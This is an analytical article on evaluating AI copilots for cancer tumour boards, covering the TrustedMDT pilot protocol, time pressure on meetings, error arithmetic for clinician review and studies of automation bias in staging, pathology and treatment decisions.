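*The TrustedMDT multi-agent ai copilot for tumour boards* (Soltan, Patel and Sharma, November 2025) sets out the protocol for a two-phase evaluation. In the first phase, the researchers run the system on anonymised past cases and compare its outputs with expert decisions and doctors' preferences. In the second, clinicians at Oxford University Hospitals use it in simulated meetings, and the researchers assess the clinicians' experience and how well the system summarises cases, supports discussion and drafts plans.

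No results from the pilot seem to have appeared since. On 25 August 2026, the University of Oxford's *An AI Copilot for Cancer Care, from Oxford University* still described the pilot as a plan for late 2025 and gave no findings. Oxford University Hospitals' listing, *Evaluation and simulated pilot deployment of “TrustedMDT-Copilot”*, gives no results or status either, and a search of the web and news coverage found no results.

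The first phase can show how often the system disagrees with experts, which is a fair start but has the usual weaknesses of concordance. It can't show how often a board would catch the system's mistakes, because no board is reviewing them. The simulated meetings in the second phase could show this if the researchers included cases with a stage they knew was wrong and counted how many the clinicians corrected. They would also need cases with a correct stage, to count how often clinicians wrongly overrode it. The university's announced aims for the second phase include neither count.

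Errors may also be easier to catch in simulated meetings than in real ones, because clinicians who know they are testing software are likely to look for its mistakes, and a simulation need not include the forty other patients on a normal list. But a simulation is the right place to show a board a wrong stage on purpose, since nobody would be treated based on it. The lead investigator designed the system, and Microsoft contributes computing and data-labelling resources, so an evaluation by an unconnected team would be valuable later. The university expects that further studies will be needed before the tool can be considered safe enough for clinical use.

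### Two or three minutes per patient

In its case for TrustedMDT, the University of Oxford says that UK teams often have less than two minutes to discuss a patient. Cancer Research UK's *Expert cancer meetings are under growing pressure* (2017) describes the research behind this figure slightly differently. Researchers observed 624 discussions at 24 meetings. The average discussion lasted three minutes, and more than half lasted two minutes or less. On average, three experts contributed to each discussion, and sometimes only one or two did.

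Those observations are about ten years old, but the pressure does not seem to have eased. In the Royal College of Radiologists' 2025 survey, a typical breast cancer meeting covered 61 to 80 patients in two to three hours, or roughly one and a half to three minutes each. A typical lung cancer meeting covered 21 to 40 patients in one to two hours, or roughly one and a half to six minutes each. The figures are rough because respondents chose from ranges. The respondents were also volunteers, who may have been unusually concerned about the meetings.

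A case discussed for two minutes has normally had more review than that, because radiologists and pathologists study it beforehand, and a well-prepared team can settle a simple case quickly. But preparation time is also limited. Lung cancer staff typically reported spending one to two hours preparing for each meeting, which is only a few minutes per patient when the list has 21 to 40 patients. *A national audit of radiology practice in cancer multidisciplinary team meetings* (2020) found that late additions to the list were preventing radiologists from giving a prepared opinion on the scans.

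The order in which a tumour board discusses patients may also affect the quality of its decisions. *A multicentre cross-sectional observational study of cancer multidisciplinary teams* analysed 822 case discussions from 30 filmed meetings of three cancer teams. Trained observers scored the quality of decision-making lower when time and workload pressures were greater, and lower in the second half of the meeting. The scores measured how the team reached its decision, so they do not show that patients discussed late received worse treatment. Still, a hospital that expects the tumour board to catch staging errors should probably not leave doubtful cases until the end.

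### The argument from the clinician's final say

People who develop or defend these tools often answer worries about mistakes by pointing out that a clinician has the final say. Prospect's *The AI will see you now* (2026) quotes a cancer researcher who works on such tools: "The human will be accountable; the AI will just be a tool." As a claim about safety, the argument goes roughly like this. A wrong stage or plan affects the patient only if a clinician accepts it, and the clinician will reject it because:

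1. the clinician has access to the source evidence, such as the scan and the reports;
2. the clinician has the skill to judge that evidence;
3. the tool's output does not distort the clinician's judgement;
4. the clinician has the time and authority to disagree.

The argument is good when all four premises are true. A radiologist who has read the PET-CT and recorded a bright mediastinal node will not easily accept N0. But each premise can fail during routine work at an ordinary hospital.

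Boards often meet without all the evidence. In the Royal College of Radiologists' survey, 40% of respondents cited unavailable pathology results as a problem for their meetings, 44% cited thin referral details and 34% cited technology. Software summaries add another risk, because a board that reads the summary in place of the reports will not see what the summary left out. Boards can postpone a decision when they notice that information is missing. Cancer Research UK describes teams that did this, and the University of Oxford puts such postponements at 7% of cases. But if the software fills in N0 when the result is missing, nothing would prompt the board to ask for it. It would be better to change the software so that it leaves the category blank when the evidence is missing and links every category to the report or image behind it.

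A reviewer may lack the expertise needed to check a particular output. A surgeon, for example, can judge whether an operation is feasible but may be unable to re-read a PET-CT. Tumour boards are meant to address this by pooling specialists' skills. One pathologist in the college's survey valued the meeting because colleagues interpret a pathology report in its full clinical context and do not act on it blindly. The filmed meetings support this to some extent, since teams scored higher when they were larger and when members asked and answered more questions. However, the person with the right skill has to be present and paying attention, and another respondent complained that people who join online are often doing other work and not listening. Pooling skills also does not help with a risk score computed directly from a tissue slide, because none of the specialists can check it.

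The objection to the third premise is automation bias, which is a particular risk when reviewers see the output before forming an opinion. Group review offers some protection, but each member may assume that someone else has checked the nodes. The most direct remedy is for the radiologist to commit to an answer before seeing the output. This reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. In studies of related tasks, some doctors still abandoned correct answers after receiving wrong advice. Telling reviewers to be careful is much easier, but I don't expect it to help as much.

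The premise that reviewers have enough time is the most clearly doubtful. A board can agree a plan in two minutes if the patient's stage is settled, but it can hardly re-stage the patient in that time. In the college's survey, 37% of respondents reported too little time to discuss patients adequately, and one said that having two to four minutes to prepare and present a case leads to "errors of omission". Developers reply that the software saves preparation time, which clinicians could spend on checking. But a hospital with a growing list may well use that time for more patients, so the reply is convincing only if the hospital reserves the time for checking.

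Even clinicians who are free to change any stage will leave many doubtful outputs uncorrected if accepting takes one click but disagreeing takes a written explanation and an argument with a senior colleague. A hospital can reduce this imbalance by asking for a brief reason in both cases.

All four premises also have to hold for the same patient. Suppose each holds for 90% of the tool's errors, independently of the others. All four would then hold for only about 66% of the errors (0.9⁴), so about a third would get through, and being accountable for those errors would not help the clinician see them.

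The argument also leaves out cases in which the tool is right and the clinician rejects a correct stage. Giving clinicians the final say therefore reduces errors only if they remove more errors than they introduce.

### Counting the errors that review removes and adds

A short formula combines the two effects:

**errors after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w**

Here *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w*, the wrong override rate, is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. The first part of the formula covers tool errors that remain after review, and the second covers new errors that the reviewer introduces. Changing N0 to N1 when the patient has N2a disease does not count towards *c*, because the stage is still wrong.

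The numbers in the following examples are hypothetical. Suppose a tool stages 1,000 patients and gets 10% wrong. The reviewer corrects 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct stages. This leaves 40 of the original 100 errors and adds 18 new ones among the 900 correct stages, so review cuts the total from 100 to 58.

Now suppose the hospital buys a better tool that stages only 2% of patients incorrectly, and the reviewer works as before. After review, eight of the tool's 20 errors remain. But the reviewer also wrongly overrides 2% of the 980 correct stages, which adds almost 20 errors. Review therefore raises the total from 20 to about 28.

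| Tool errors in 1,000 patients (illustrative) | Errors that survive review | Errors the reviewer adds | Total after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 20 | 8 | about 20 | about 28 |

Review reduces the number of errors only when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. With these values of *c* and *w*, the two sides are equal when the tool is wrong in about 3.2% of cases. Below that rate, the same reviewer adds more errors than they remove. The tools described earlier with percentage results for lymph nodes got N wrong in roughly 8 to 35% of cases, so a reviewer this good would have reduced the number of errors for all of them. The formula does not justify removing human review from current staging tools.

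Counting errors can also mislead, because some do more harm than others. In the example with the better tool, the reviewer corrects 12 errors and adds almost 20. Suppose the corrected errors were missed mediastinal nodes and the added ones were clean nodes that the reviewer called suspicious. Most of the added errors might then lead to a needle sample that clears the node. Many hospitals would accept that exchange, but they would not accept one in which the reviewer's mistakes sent almost 20 patients with curable cancer to treatment for stage IV disease.

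The average value of *c* can hide a similar problem. Suppose that the first tool's 100 errors are 50 false alarms and 50 missed nodes. False alarms are relatively easy to catch because the tool's mark shows the reviewer where to look, so suppose the reviewer corrects 90% of them but only 30% of the missed nodes. The overall rate is still 60% and 40 errors still remain, but 35 of them are missed nodes. A hospital that measured only the average would not know that its reviewers fail to correct most of the missed nodes, which are the errors that concern it most.

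*c* and *w* probably change when the tool improves. The errors of a better tool are probably harder to spot, and a reviewer who rarely finds a mistake is likely to search less carefully. That reviewer will also make fewer wrong overrides. Suppose that with the 2% tool, *c* falls to 30% and *w* to 0.5%. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer misses 14 of the tool's 20 errors and adds about five, so checking every case only reduces the total from 20 to about 19.

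The same arithmetic works when the clinician judges first. Here *e* is the clinician's own error rate, *c* is the share of those errors that the tool's answer leads the clinician to correct, and *w* is the rate of wrong reversals. A good tool helps clinicians correct many mistakes and leads them to abandon few correct answers, but its accuracy alone does not show whether it does this.

### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

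In another illustration, the earlier tool, with 100 errors in 1,000 patients, flags 200 cases as uncertain, and these include 76 of the errors. A reviewer with the same *c* and *w* checks only the flagged cases.

- Of the 76 errors among the flagged cases, about 30 survive.
- Of the 124 correct stages among them, the reviewer wrongly overrides two or three.
- The 24 errors among the other 800 cases go through without review.

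About 57 errors remain in total, practically the same as the 58 left after reviewing every case, with a fifth of the work. The other 800 cases have an error rate of 3%, just below the 3.2% at which this reviewer would add as many errors as they remove. Checking them would remove about 14 errors and add about 16.

The better reason for selective review is that clinicians could spend the time it saves on the flagged cases. If this let them correct 80% of the errors there instead of 60%, the total would fall to about 42. In 2017, Cancer Research UK similarly recommended that smaller groups handle straightforward patients so that full tumour board meetings had more time for complicated ones.

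The figure of 76 depends on flagged cases being more likely to be wrong than the rest. If they were not, the 200 flagged cases would hold only 20 errors, and about 92 errors would remain after the review. The staging studies described earlier did not test stated confidence, so 76 is a hypothetical figure for how such a tool might perform.

Missed nodes are especially likely to go unreviewed. If the report leaves out our patient's node, the text contains nothing that would make a report-reading tool flag the N0, so this could be one of the 24 errors that nobody reviews. Uncertainty flags are better suited to hedged wording such as "possible invasion", where the text states the doubt.

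A hospital that reviews selectively therefore needs to audit the cases it does not review. Suppose 24 of the 800 unreviewed patients have the wrong stage, and radiologists re-read a random 100 cases and find every error in that sample. They would find three errors on average, but about one time in 25 they would find none. A clean audit of 100 cases is encouraging, but the hospital should keep sampling.

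### When two readers share an error

In theory, independent readings are much safer. Suppose a doctor and a tool each stage the same 1,000 patients as having cancerous nodes or not, and each is wrong about 100 of them. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about 10 patients, and those errors go through because the two readings agree. In another 180 cases, exactly one of them is wrong, and a third judge decides. If the judge is wrong in 10% of these, 18 more errors remain, for a total of 28.

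In practice, readers' errors are usually related. A node may be too small to see on the scan, or both readers may work from a report that omits it. Suppose that for such reasons both are wrong about the same 60 patients. The table shows how the result changes, even though each reader is as accurate as before.

| Errors the two readers share (illustrative) | Cases that go to the third judge | Judge's errors | Total errors |
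|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (unrelated) | 180 | 18 | 28 |
| 60 | 80 | 8 | 68 |
| 100 (identical) | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The doctor and the tool agree more often as their shared errors increase. They disagree about 180 patients in the top row and about 80 in the middle row, so a hospital that took agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the middle arrangement, which has more than twice as many errors. A better third judge would hardly help, because even a perfect one would leave 60 errors in the middle row in cases the judge never sees.

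Hospitals can reduce shared errors by giving the two readers different evidence. If the tool stages the patient from the radiology report, the doctor should stage from the scan before reading the report. Two language models that read the same report are a weak substitute, even if they come from different companies, because neither can find a node that the report leaves out. Combining a tool that reads reports with one that marks nodes on the PET-CT would be more useful. For the patient with the 2.5 cm tumour, the image tool might mark the node that the radiologist did not mention, and the disagreement would send the case to someone who could check the scan.

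## How well reviewers catch staging errors

Most studies of people working with these tools test tasks narrower than staging, such as searching a lymph node for cancer or checking a report for omissions, which bear directly on the N and T categories. They do not measure how often reviewers correct a wrong cancer stage or change a correct one to a wrong one. Experiments on skin lesions, mammograms and brain scans are only indirect evidence about staging, but some of them tested what doctors do when researchers deliberately make the tool give wrong answers, which most staging studies did not.

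### A trial in breast cancer

Sentinel nodes are the first lymph nodes that fluid from a tumour reaches. In breast cancer, surgeons remove them to check whether the cancer has spread to the armpit, and a pathologist searches them for deposits that may be less than a millimetre wide. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) describes CONFIDENT-B, a trial of a tool for this search in routine work at University Medical Center Utrecht. The pathologists switched every two weeks between working with and without the tool, which put 100 sentinel node specimens in the assisted group and 90 in the control group.

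The tool, Visiopharm's Metastasis Detection app, outlines suspicious cells in red, orange or yellow, from most to least likely to be cancer. Pathologists in both groups first looked at slides with the ordinary stain. If they saw no cancer, the laboratory added immunohistochemistry, an antibody stain that turns tumour cells brown. The extra stain helped protect patients from missed cancer and also showed what the pathologists had overlooked.

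Deposits of 2 mm or more are macrometastases, and those between 0.2 and 2 mm are micrometastases. Both usually affect treatment. Isolated tumour cells, in clusters of at most 0.2 mm, matter only for patients who had drug treatment before surgery. For each kind of deposit, the table shows how many specimens the pathologists recognised before the extra stain and how many the tool had marked.

| Largest deposit | Pathologist without the tool | Pathologist with the tool | Marked by the tool, both groups |
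|---|---|---|---|
| Macrometastasis | 12 of 13 | 4 of 4 | 17 of 17 |
| Micrometastasis | 7 of 14 | 8 of 10 | 23 of 24 |
| Isolated tumour cells | 0 of 7 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 18 |
| All | 19 of 34 (56%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 48 of 59 (81%) |

Overall sensitivity, the share of cancerous specimens that the pathologists recognised, hardly differed between the groups. But the assisted group happened to have far fewer large deposits, which are easy to see, so the overall figures understate the tool's help. If the assisted pathologists had examined the control group's 34 cases and recognised each kind of deposit at the same rate as in their own cases, they would have found about 26, instead of the 19 that the control group found. The abstract's claim of "up to 30% improved sensitivity" comes from micrometastases, for which sensitivity was 50% without the tool and 80% with it. This difference is based on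 24 cases and could easily be due to chance.

The same imbalance affects the trial's main result, how often pathologists needed the extra stain to detect a metastasis. They needed it in 10 of 25 cases with the tool and 15 of 34 without, a ratio of 0.91, which is not a significant difference. After the researchers adjusted for the size of the deposits, the ratio fell to 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.88). Specimens with metastases used 85 extra stains in the assisted group and 150 in the control group. However, every specimen that looked clean still needed the extra stain. These made up 85 of the 100 assisted specimens and 71 of the 90 others, so the tool did not lower the overall share of specimens that needed it. The researchers estimate that the trial saved about €3,000, not counting the price of the software.

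Pathologists took an average of 3 minutes 41 seconds per specimen with the tool and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it, even though the assisted specimens had more slides. This comparison is based on 27 timings, which a researcher took with a stopwatch while sitting beside the pathologist. One pathologist accounted for 23 of them.

In the assisted group, the tool marked the cancer in 18 of the 25 specimens with metastases, but the pathologists recognised it in only 15, so they must have passed over correct marks in at least three specimens. One of these contained a micrometastasis that the tool had outlined in yellow and orange. Each slide had about ten marks, seven of them yellow, and most yellow marks were on harmless structures such as blood vessels and nerves.

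Van Dooijeweert and colleagues propose dropping the extra stain for patients who had no drug treatment before surgery. They argue that the tool missed only one micrometastasis, which was in heavily burned tissue and which nobody could have seen on the ordinary slide. But the pathologist's report is what matters for the patient, and pathologists using the tool missed two of the ten micrometastases. The stain corrected both errors. I would want a much larger trial before removing it.

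CONFIDENT-B was also a non-randomised trial at one laboratory, where the pathologists knew when they had the tool. They also knew that the stain would follow if they saw nothing, so they may have searched less carefully. The trial could not detect overstaging, because nobody ordered a confirming stain when a pathologist reported cancer. A metastasis reported because of a false mark would have counted as a correct diagnosis.

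### The same tool in other cancers

In *AI for pathologists*, Vazzano, Challa and colleagues (2026) at Ohio State University tested the same tool on 172 lymph node slides from 12 types of cancer. Five experienced pathologists and one trainee read every slide three times, at least two weeks apart. They used the ordinary stain alone, then the stain with the tool's marks, and finally the stain with immunohistochemistry.

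| Method | Average time per slide | Average sensitivity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stain | 54.7 seconds | 88.7% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary stain and tool | 42.1 seconds | 89.1% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary stain and immunohistochemistry | 26.2 seconds | 95.4% | 97.3% |

The tool saved about 13 seconds per slide and prevented almost no errors. Everyone read the slides without the tool first, so familiarity with the slides may account for some of the time saved. The accuracy figures may also be biased in the tool's favor, because the researchers used its marks as part of the reference standard.

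Vazzano and colleagues call the three methods comparably accurate because the differences were not significant. I don't think the data support this for the antibody stain, which cut the average number of misread slides from 11.5 to 4.6. With only six readers and a correction for three comparisons, their test could not have found a significant difference even if all six had done better with the stain.

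The number of marks may limit how useful such a tool is in practice. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Sentinel Lymph Node Metastasis Detection in Cervical Cancer*, Baeten, Hoogendam and colleagues (2024) ran the tool on 473 slides from 21 patients with known cancer in their sentinel nodes. It marked all 25 nodes with a micrometastasis or macrometastasis visible on the ordinary slides, but it also produced a median of 128 marks per patient (range 32 to 2,093). Without the frozen sections, which are lower-quality slides that laboratories prepare during an operation, the median was 81.

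Checking 128 marks at two seconds each would take more than four minutes. Many marks cluster together, so the real time might be shorter, but Baeten and colleagues did not measure it because no pathologist used the tool to make a diagnosis. They counted a mark of any colour as a success, so one macrometastasis counted as detected with only a yellow outline. In Utrecht, a pathologist overlooked a deposit with yellow and orange outlines. A tool's perfect sensitivity is therefore weak evidence of how many metastases a busy reviewer would find with it.

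### When radiologists changed the stage

A language model that reads only the radiology report cannot find a node that the report omits, but it can flag that the report doesn't cover that part of the body. In *Beyond Reporting*, Asari, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) tested this on MRI reports for 38 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which begins behind the nose. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the T category and for a list of unmentioned structures that would raise the category if the tumour had invaded them.

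Two radiologists then checked the flagged structures on the scans. They revised two of the 38 T categories from T3 to T4, because one tumour had grown into the skull cavity and the other involved a cranial nerve. This is some of the most direct evidence available of people correcting real staging errors after seeing a model's output.

The model produced 208 flags for structures missing from the reports, and the researchers judged 127 of these flags wrong, or 3.34 per patient. Many of the wrong flags named structures that do not appear in the staging rules or could not have raised that patient's category. The model also flagged only 81 of the 208 relevant structures that the reports had left out (the two totals of 208 match by coincidence). A fixed checklist might do better, since only 13 structures can raise a T1 tumour to a higher category and a checklist would always include all of them.

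Asari and colleagues had no control group, so radiologists might have found the same two errors just by looking at the scans again. The exercise could uncover understaging but not overstaging, because the model listed only reasons to raise the category. The oldest scans were from 1999, and the researchers did not test whether the flags would have changed anyone's treatment.

A limited search found one study in which radiologists assigned a full TNM stage before and after seeing a tool's answer. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), ten radiologists staged lung cancer from PET-CT scans, then could revise the stage after seeing a mock AI recommendation and again after seeing an explanation for it. This is a good way to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the explanation. But each radiologist staged only three patients, so there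 were at most 30 cases, far too few to estimate how often radiologists abandon a correct stage.

### Gains that nobody observed

Some articles give results for "model-assisted" readers who never used the model. *Preoperative esophageal cancer staging assessment based on intravoxel incoherent motion* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2025) used MRI scans from 80 patients before surgery for oesophageal cancer to distinguish T1–T2 from T3–T4a tumours. Two radiologists were right in 69% and 70% of patients. A statistical model based on measurements of how water and blood move through the tumour was right in 70%. With "model assistance", the radiologists' accuracy supposedly rose to 90% and 88%.

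The methods section does not describe radiologists reading with the model's help. According to that section, the researchers calculated the "maximum accuracy achievable" from the radiologists' separate readings and the model's predictions. The results are consistent with counting a patient as correctly staged if either the radiologist or the model was right. If two judges are each wrong in 30% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 9% of cases, and at least one will be right in the other 91%.

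A real radiologist who disagreed with the model would not know which of them was right. To reach 90%, the radiologist would have to accept every useful correction and never change a correct reading to a wrong one. The lymph node figures, in which calculated sensitivity rose from about 40% to 76%, have the same problem. These numbers are upper limits on what assistance could achieve and do not show that it helped anyone.

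Other studies avoid this mistake by reporting the two sets of answers separately. In *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection*, the radiologists and the tool agreed on 35 of 46 patients, and pathology confirmed 33 of those 35 answers. This is encouraging for hospitals that want to use independent readings, but the sample is small and the comparison does not show who would have settled the other 11 cases correctly. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a 2026 study of prostate cancer grading, compares an AI tool with 11 unaided pathologists and states that this cannot show how pathologists would accept, change or reject the tool's output.

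### When wrong advice replaces a right answer

To measure wrong reversals, researchers need to know what the reviewer thought before seeing the tool's answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment that recorded this for 28 pathology staff, 25 of them qualified pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they assessed the same images again with a tool's prediction on screen, which gave 560 assisted estimates.

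This task informs molecular testing rather than staging, so the experiment is indirect evidence about how reviewers handle staging errors. A gene test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimated how many tumour cells were in our lung cancer patient's sample, the laboratory might wrongly report no EGFR mutation and the patient might receive an unsuitable drug, but the cancer would still be stage IIB.

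An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because 25% is the minimum for one common method of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 cases, a participant crossed that line to agree with the tool. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 made a correct estimate wrong. Even so, the average error of the estimates fell from about 14 percentage points to about 12.

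Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560 cases). The 560 cases include all those in which the tool was right, as well as cases in which the participant's first estimate was already wrong. Participants could not have abandoned a correct estimate for wrong advice in either situation, so the 7% does not measure how often they gave in to wrong advice. The rate that matters for oversight is how often participants switched when their first estimate was correct and the advice was wrong.

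The article does not give the number of such cases. The reversal rate would be about 13% if there were 300 and about 25% if there were 150. Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the tool, since people do not always give the same estimate twice. No group repeated the task without assistance, so it is unclear how often estimates would cross the threshold without the tool.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a task other than staging. In it, 223 dermatologists rated 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. After rating each image, they saw an AI tool's advice and could change their answer. The researchers had deliberately made the advice wrong for five images.

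| First answer | Tool's advice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 |

When the tool contradicted a correct answer, the dermatologists changed it in 82 of 569 cases (14.4%). The tumour cell study divided by all cases, which here would give only 1.5% (82 of 5,352). Chance explains very little of the 14.4%, because the dermatologists changed only six of 2,853 correct answers when the tool agreed with them.

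In this experiment, ignoring the tool's correct advice hurt the dermatologists' accuracy far more than automation bias did. In 1,245 cases the dermatologist's first answer was wrong, the tool was right, and the final answer was still wrong. Their accuracy rose only from 64% to 65%, although the tool was right 79% of the time and they had been told it was about 80% accurate. The 64% should not be taken as their normal performance, because they had only an image to go on and the researchers counted hesitant answers near the middle of the scale as wrong.

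### Time pressure

In the tumour cell experiment, participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. In each condition, they made 19 wrong reversals in 280 estimates. However, time pressure made them move further towards the tool's prediction. On a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

The wrong reversals also seemed more serious under time pressure. The final estimates missed the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without the countdown. An earlier article on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), also reports greater reliance on the tool in these cases (0.65 against 0.58). But with only 19 reversals in each group and a wide spread of errors, these differences could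 be due to chance.

The equal number of reversals is not good evidence that a tumour board can review a stage safely in two minutes. Everyone in the experiment had the image in front of them and had to enter an estimate, but a reviewer in a crowded meeting may not open the scan at all. A ten-second timer also does not reproduce the tiredness of a long meeting.

### Experience and trust

More experienced readers seem to resist wrong advice better, although the clearest evidence comes from outside staging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned standard risk categories to 50 mammograms. The radiologists were shown suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

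| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. This effect is much larger than in the skin lesion study, possibly because the dermatologists had to answer before they saw the advice, whereas the radiologists saw the suggestion with the mammogram. That would support asking clinicians to judge first, but the tasks and the readers were too different to be sure that the order caused the difference.

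False marks on a scan can also mislead inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without an AI tool. On scans where the tool had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating for suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without the tool, but in only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the tool.

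The lung cancer program that Heimer and colleagues tested detected 95.8% of the cancerous lesions but also marked many false metastases. Experienced radiologists might dismiss most of these false marks, but a trainee reviewing them alone might accept more of them.

A senior reviewer may be a good safeguard against a tool's mistakes but still gain little from its correct answers. In the skin lesion study, more experienced dermatologists relied less on the tool, whether it was right or wrong. Those with more than five years of experience improved by about one percentage point with its help, much the same as their junior colleagues.

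Readers may also treat an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes second readers who reviewed a first opinion from either AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the second readers' odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because AI raised more false alarms than human first readers did.

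### Confidence and practice

A tool's displayed confidence can lead a reviewer to skip a correct mark. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues think the pathologist in CONFIDENT-B probably missed the outlined micrometastasis because its marks were yellow and orange, although Visiopharm warns that the colours are not confidence ratings in the ordinary sense. Hiding the yellow marks would remove most false alarms, but it would also have hidden the only mark on one of the cervical cancer macrometastases.

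A reviewer's confidence is not a reliable warning sign either. In the tumour cell experiment, participants' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 when they had the tool, and they relied on it more when they were more confident in the assisted answer. Greater reliance was also weakly associated with lower confidence in the first, unaided estimate. A hospital that uses confidence to decide which cases to recheck should therefore record it before the reviewer sees the tool's answer.

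If experienced reviewers are the best protection against a wrong stage, hospitals also need to preserve their skill. A trainee who always sees the tool's marks gets little practice in searching a node or a scan alone, and a senior reader might become slower or less thorough at it. The experiments described here cannot show whether this happens, because none of them followed readers through months of regular use and then tested them without the tool. A hospital could find out by keeping some weeks free of the tool, as in the alternating fortnights in Utrecht, and comparing the unaided readings with later pathology to see whether its readers start to miss more nodes.

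## How clinicians respond to treatment recommendations

A tumour board can't check a treatment plan as definitively as a radiologist can check an N0 (no spread to nearby lymph nodes) by looking at the node again on the PET-CT. Specialists can disagree about the best plan even when they agree on the facts, and the patient's outcome may take years to appear. In two experiments, one on radiotherapy and one on myeloma, a blood cancer, clinicians often changed their treatment choice after seeing an AI's output. Neither experiment could show whether the new choices were better.

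### Why a plan is harder to check than a stage

If software recommends surgery alone for the patient with the 2.5 cm tumour because it has recorded N0, the mistake is factual, and anyone who finds the cancerous node can show that the plan is based on the wrong stage. But the software might correctly stage the patient as T1c N2a M0, which is stage IIB, and recommend chemotherapy with immunotherapy before surgery. The international panel described earlier could not reach a consensus on this treatment for stage II disease, so a surgeon who rejects the plan may simply agree with the panel's minority.

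One patient's outcome rarely settles such a dispute, because nobody sees how that patient would have done on the other treatment. In the PRODIGY trial of stomach cancer, described earlier, eight-year survival differed by only eight percentage points between the two chemotherapy schedules, and both groups included many deaths and many survivors. A doctor who treated 25 patients on each schedule would expect only two more survivors on the better one after eight years, and chance could easily hide or reverse that difference.

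Doctors face the same difficulty outside cancer. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied treatment decisions in sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection whose outcome is clear much sooner than cancer's. Some sepsis treatment strategies are associated with lower death rates than others, but a doctor can't necessarily know which is best for a given patient when choosing one.

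### Reliance, trust and agreement

Appropriate reliance means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. It describes what clinicians do, whereas trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking clinicians to rate their trust in the tool. Agreement means only that the clinician and the tool reached the same answer. An oncologist who chose chemotherapy with immunotherapy before seeing the software recommend it agrees with the software but did not rely on it.

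Measuring appropriate reliance requires two rates: how often clinicians accept good advice when their own first choice was worse, and how often they keep a good first choice when the advice is bad. In the skin lesion experiment described earlier, the first rate was only 10% and the second was 86%, a difference that a single rate of following the tool would have hidden.

The researchers could calculate those numbers because they knew which lesions were malignant. Someone who studies treatment advice has to find a substitute for that known answer. A guideline often allows several treatments, and a panel of experts may share the habits of the clinicians it is judging. The tool's own predictions are the easiest substitute to obtain, but they can't expose the tool's mistakes. *Artificial intelligence in multidisciplinary tumor boards* (2025) puts typical agreement between AI and tumour boards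 at 70–90%, but concordance studies usually stop before any clinician responds to the advice, so they don't show how it affects clinicians' decisions.

### Choosing a radiotherapy dose

In the most detailed experiment on cancer treatment, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025, *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*) asked physicians and residents at two US institutions to choose the dose for the rest of a past patient's radiotherapy. The lung cancer course had 30 daily sessions, normally at 2 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose) each, and the clinicians set the dose for roughly the last ten. The liver cancer course had up to five sessions, normally at 10 Gy each, and they set the dose for the last two.

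For each patient, the experiment went as follows.

1. The clinician saw the patient's details, the scans and the treatment plan so far, chose a dose per session, and rated their confidence from 0 to 5.
2. The software, ARCliDS, displayed its recommended dose. It also plotted the estimated chances of controlling the tumour and of damaging healthy tissue across the range of possible doses.
3. The clinician chose again, and rated both their confidence and their trust in that recommendation. They could not go back and change the first answer.

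| | Lung cancer | Liver cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians and patients | 9 clinicians, 8 patients | 8 clinicians, 9 patients |
| Decisions changed | 41 of 72 (57%) | 34 of 72 (47%) |
| Changes that raised the estimated chances of both tumour control and complications | 31 of 41 | 9 of 34 |
| Agreement among clinicians, before and after the advice | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.12 and 0.20 |

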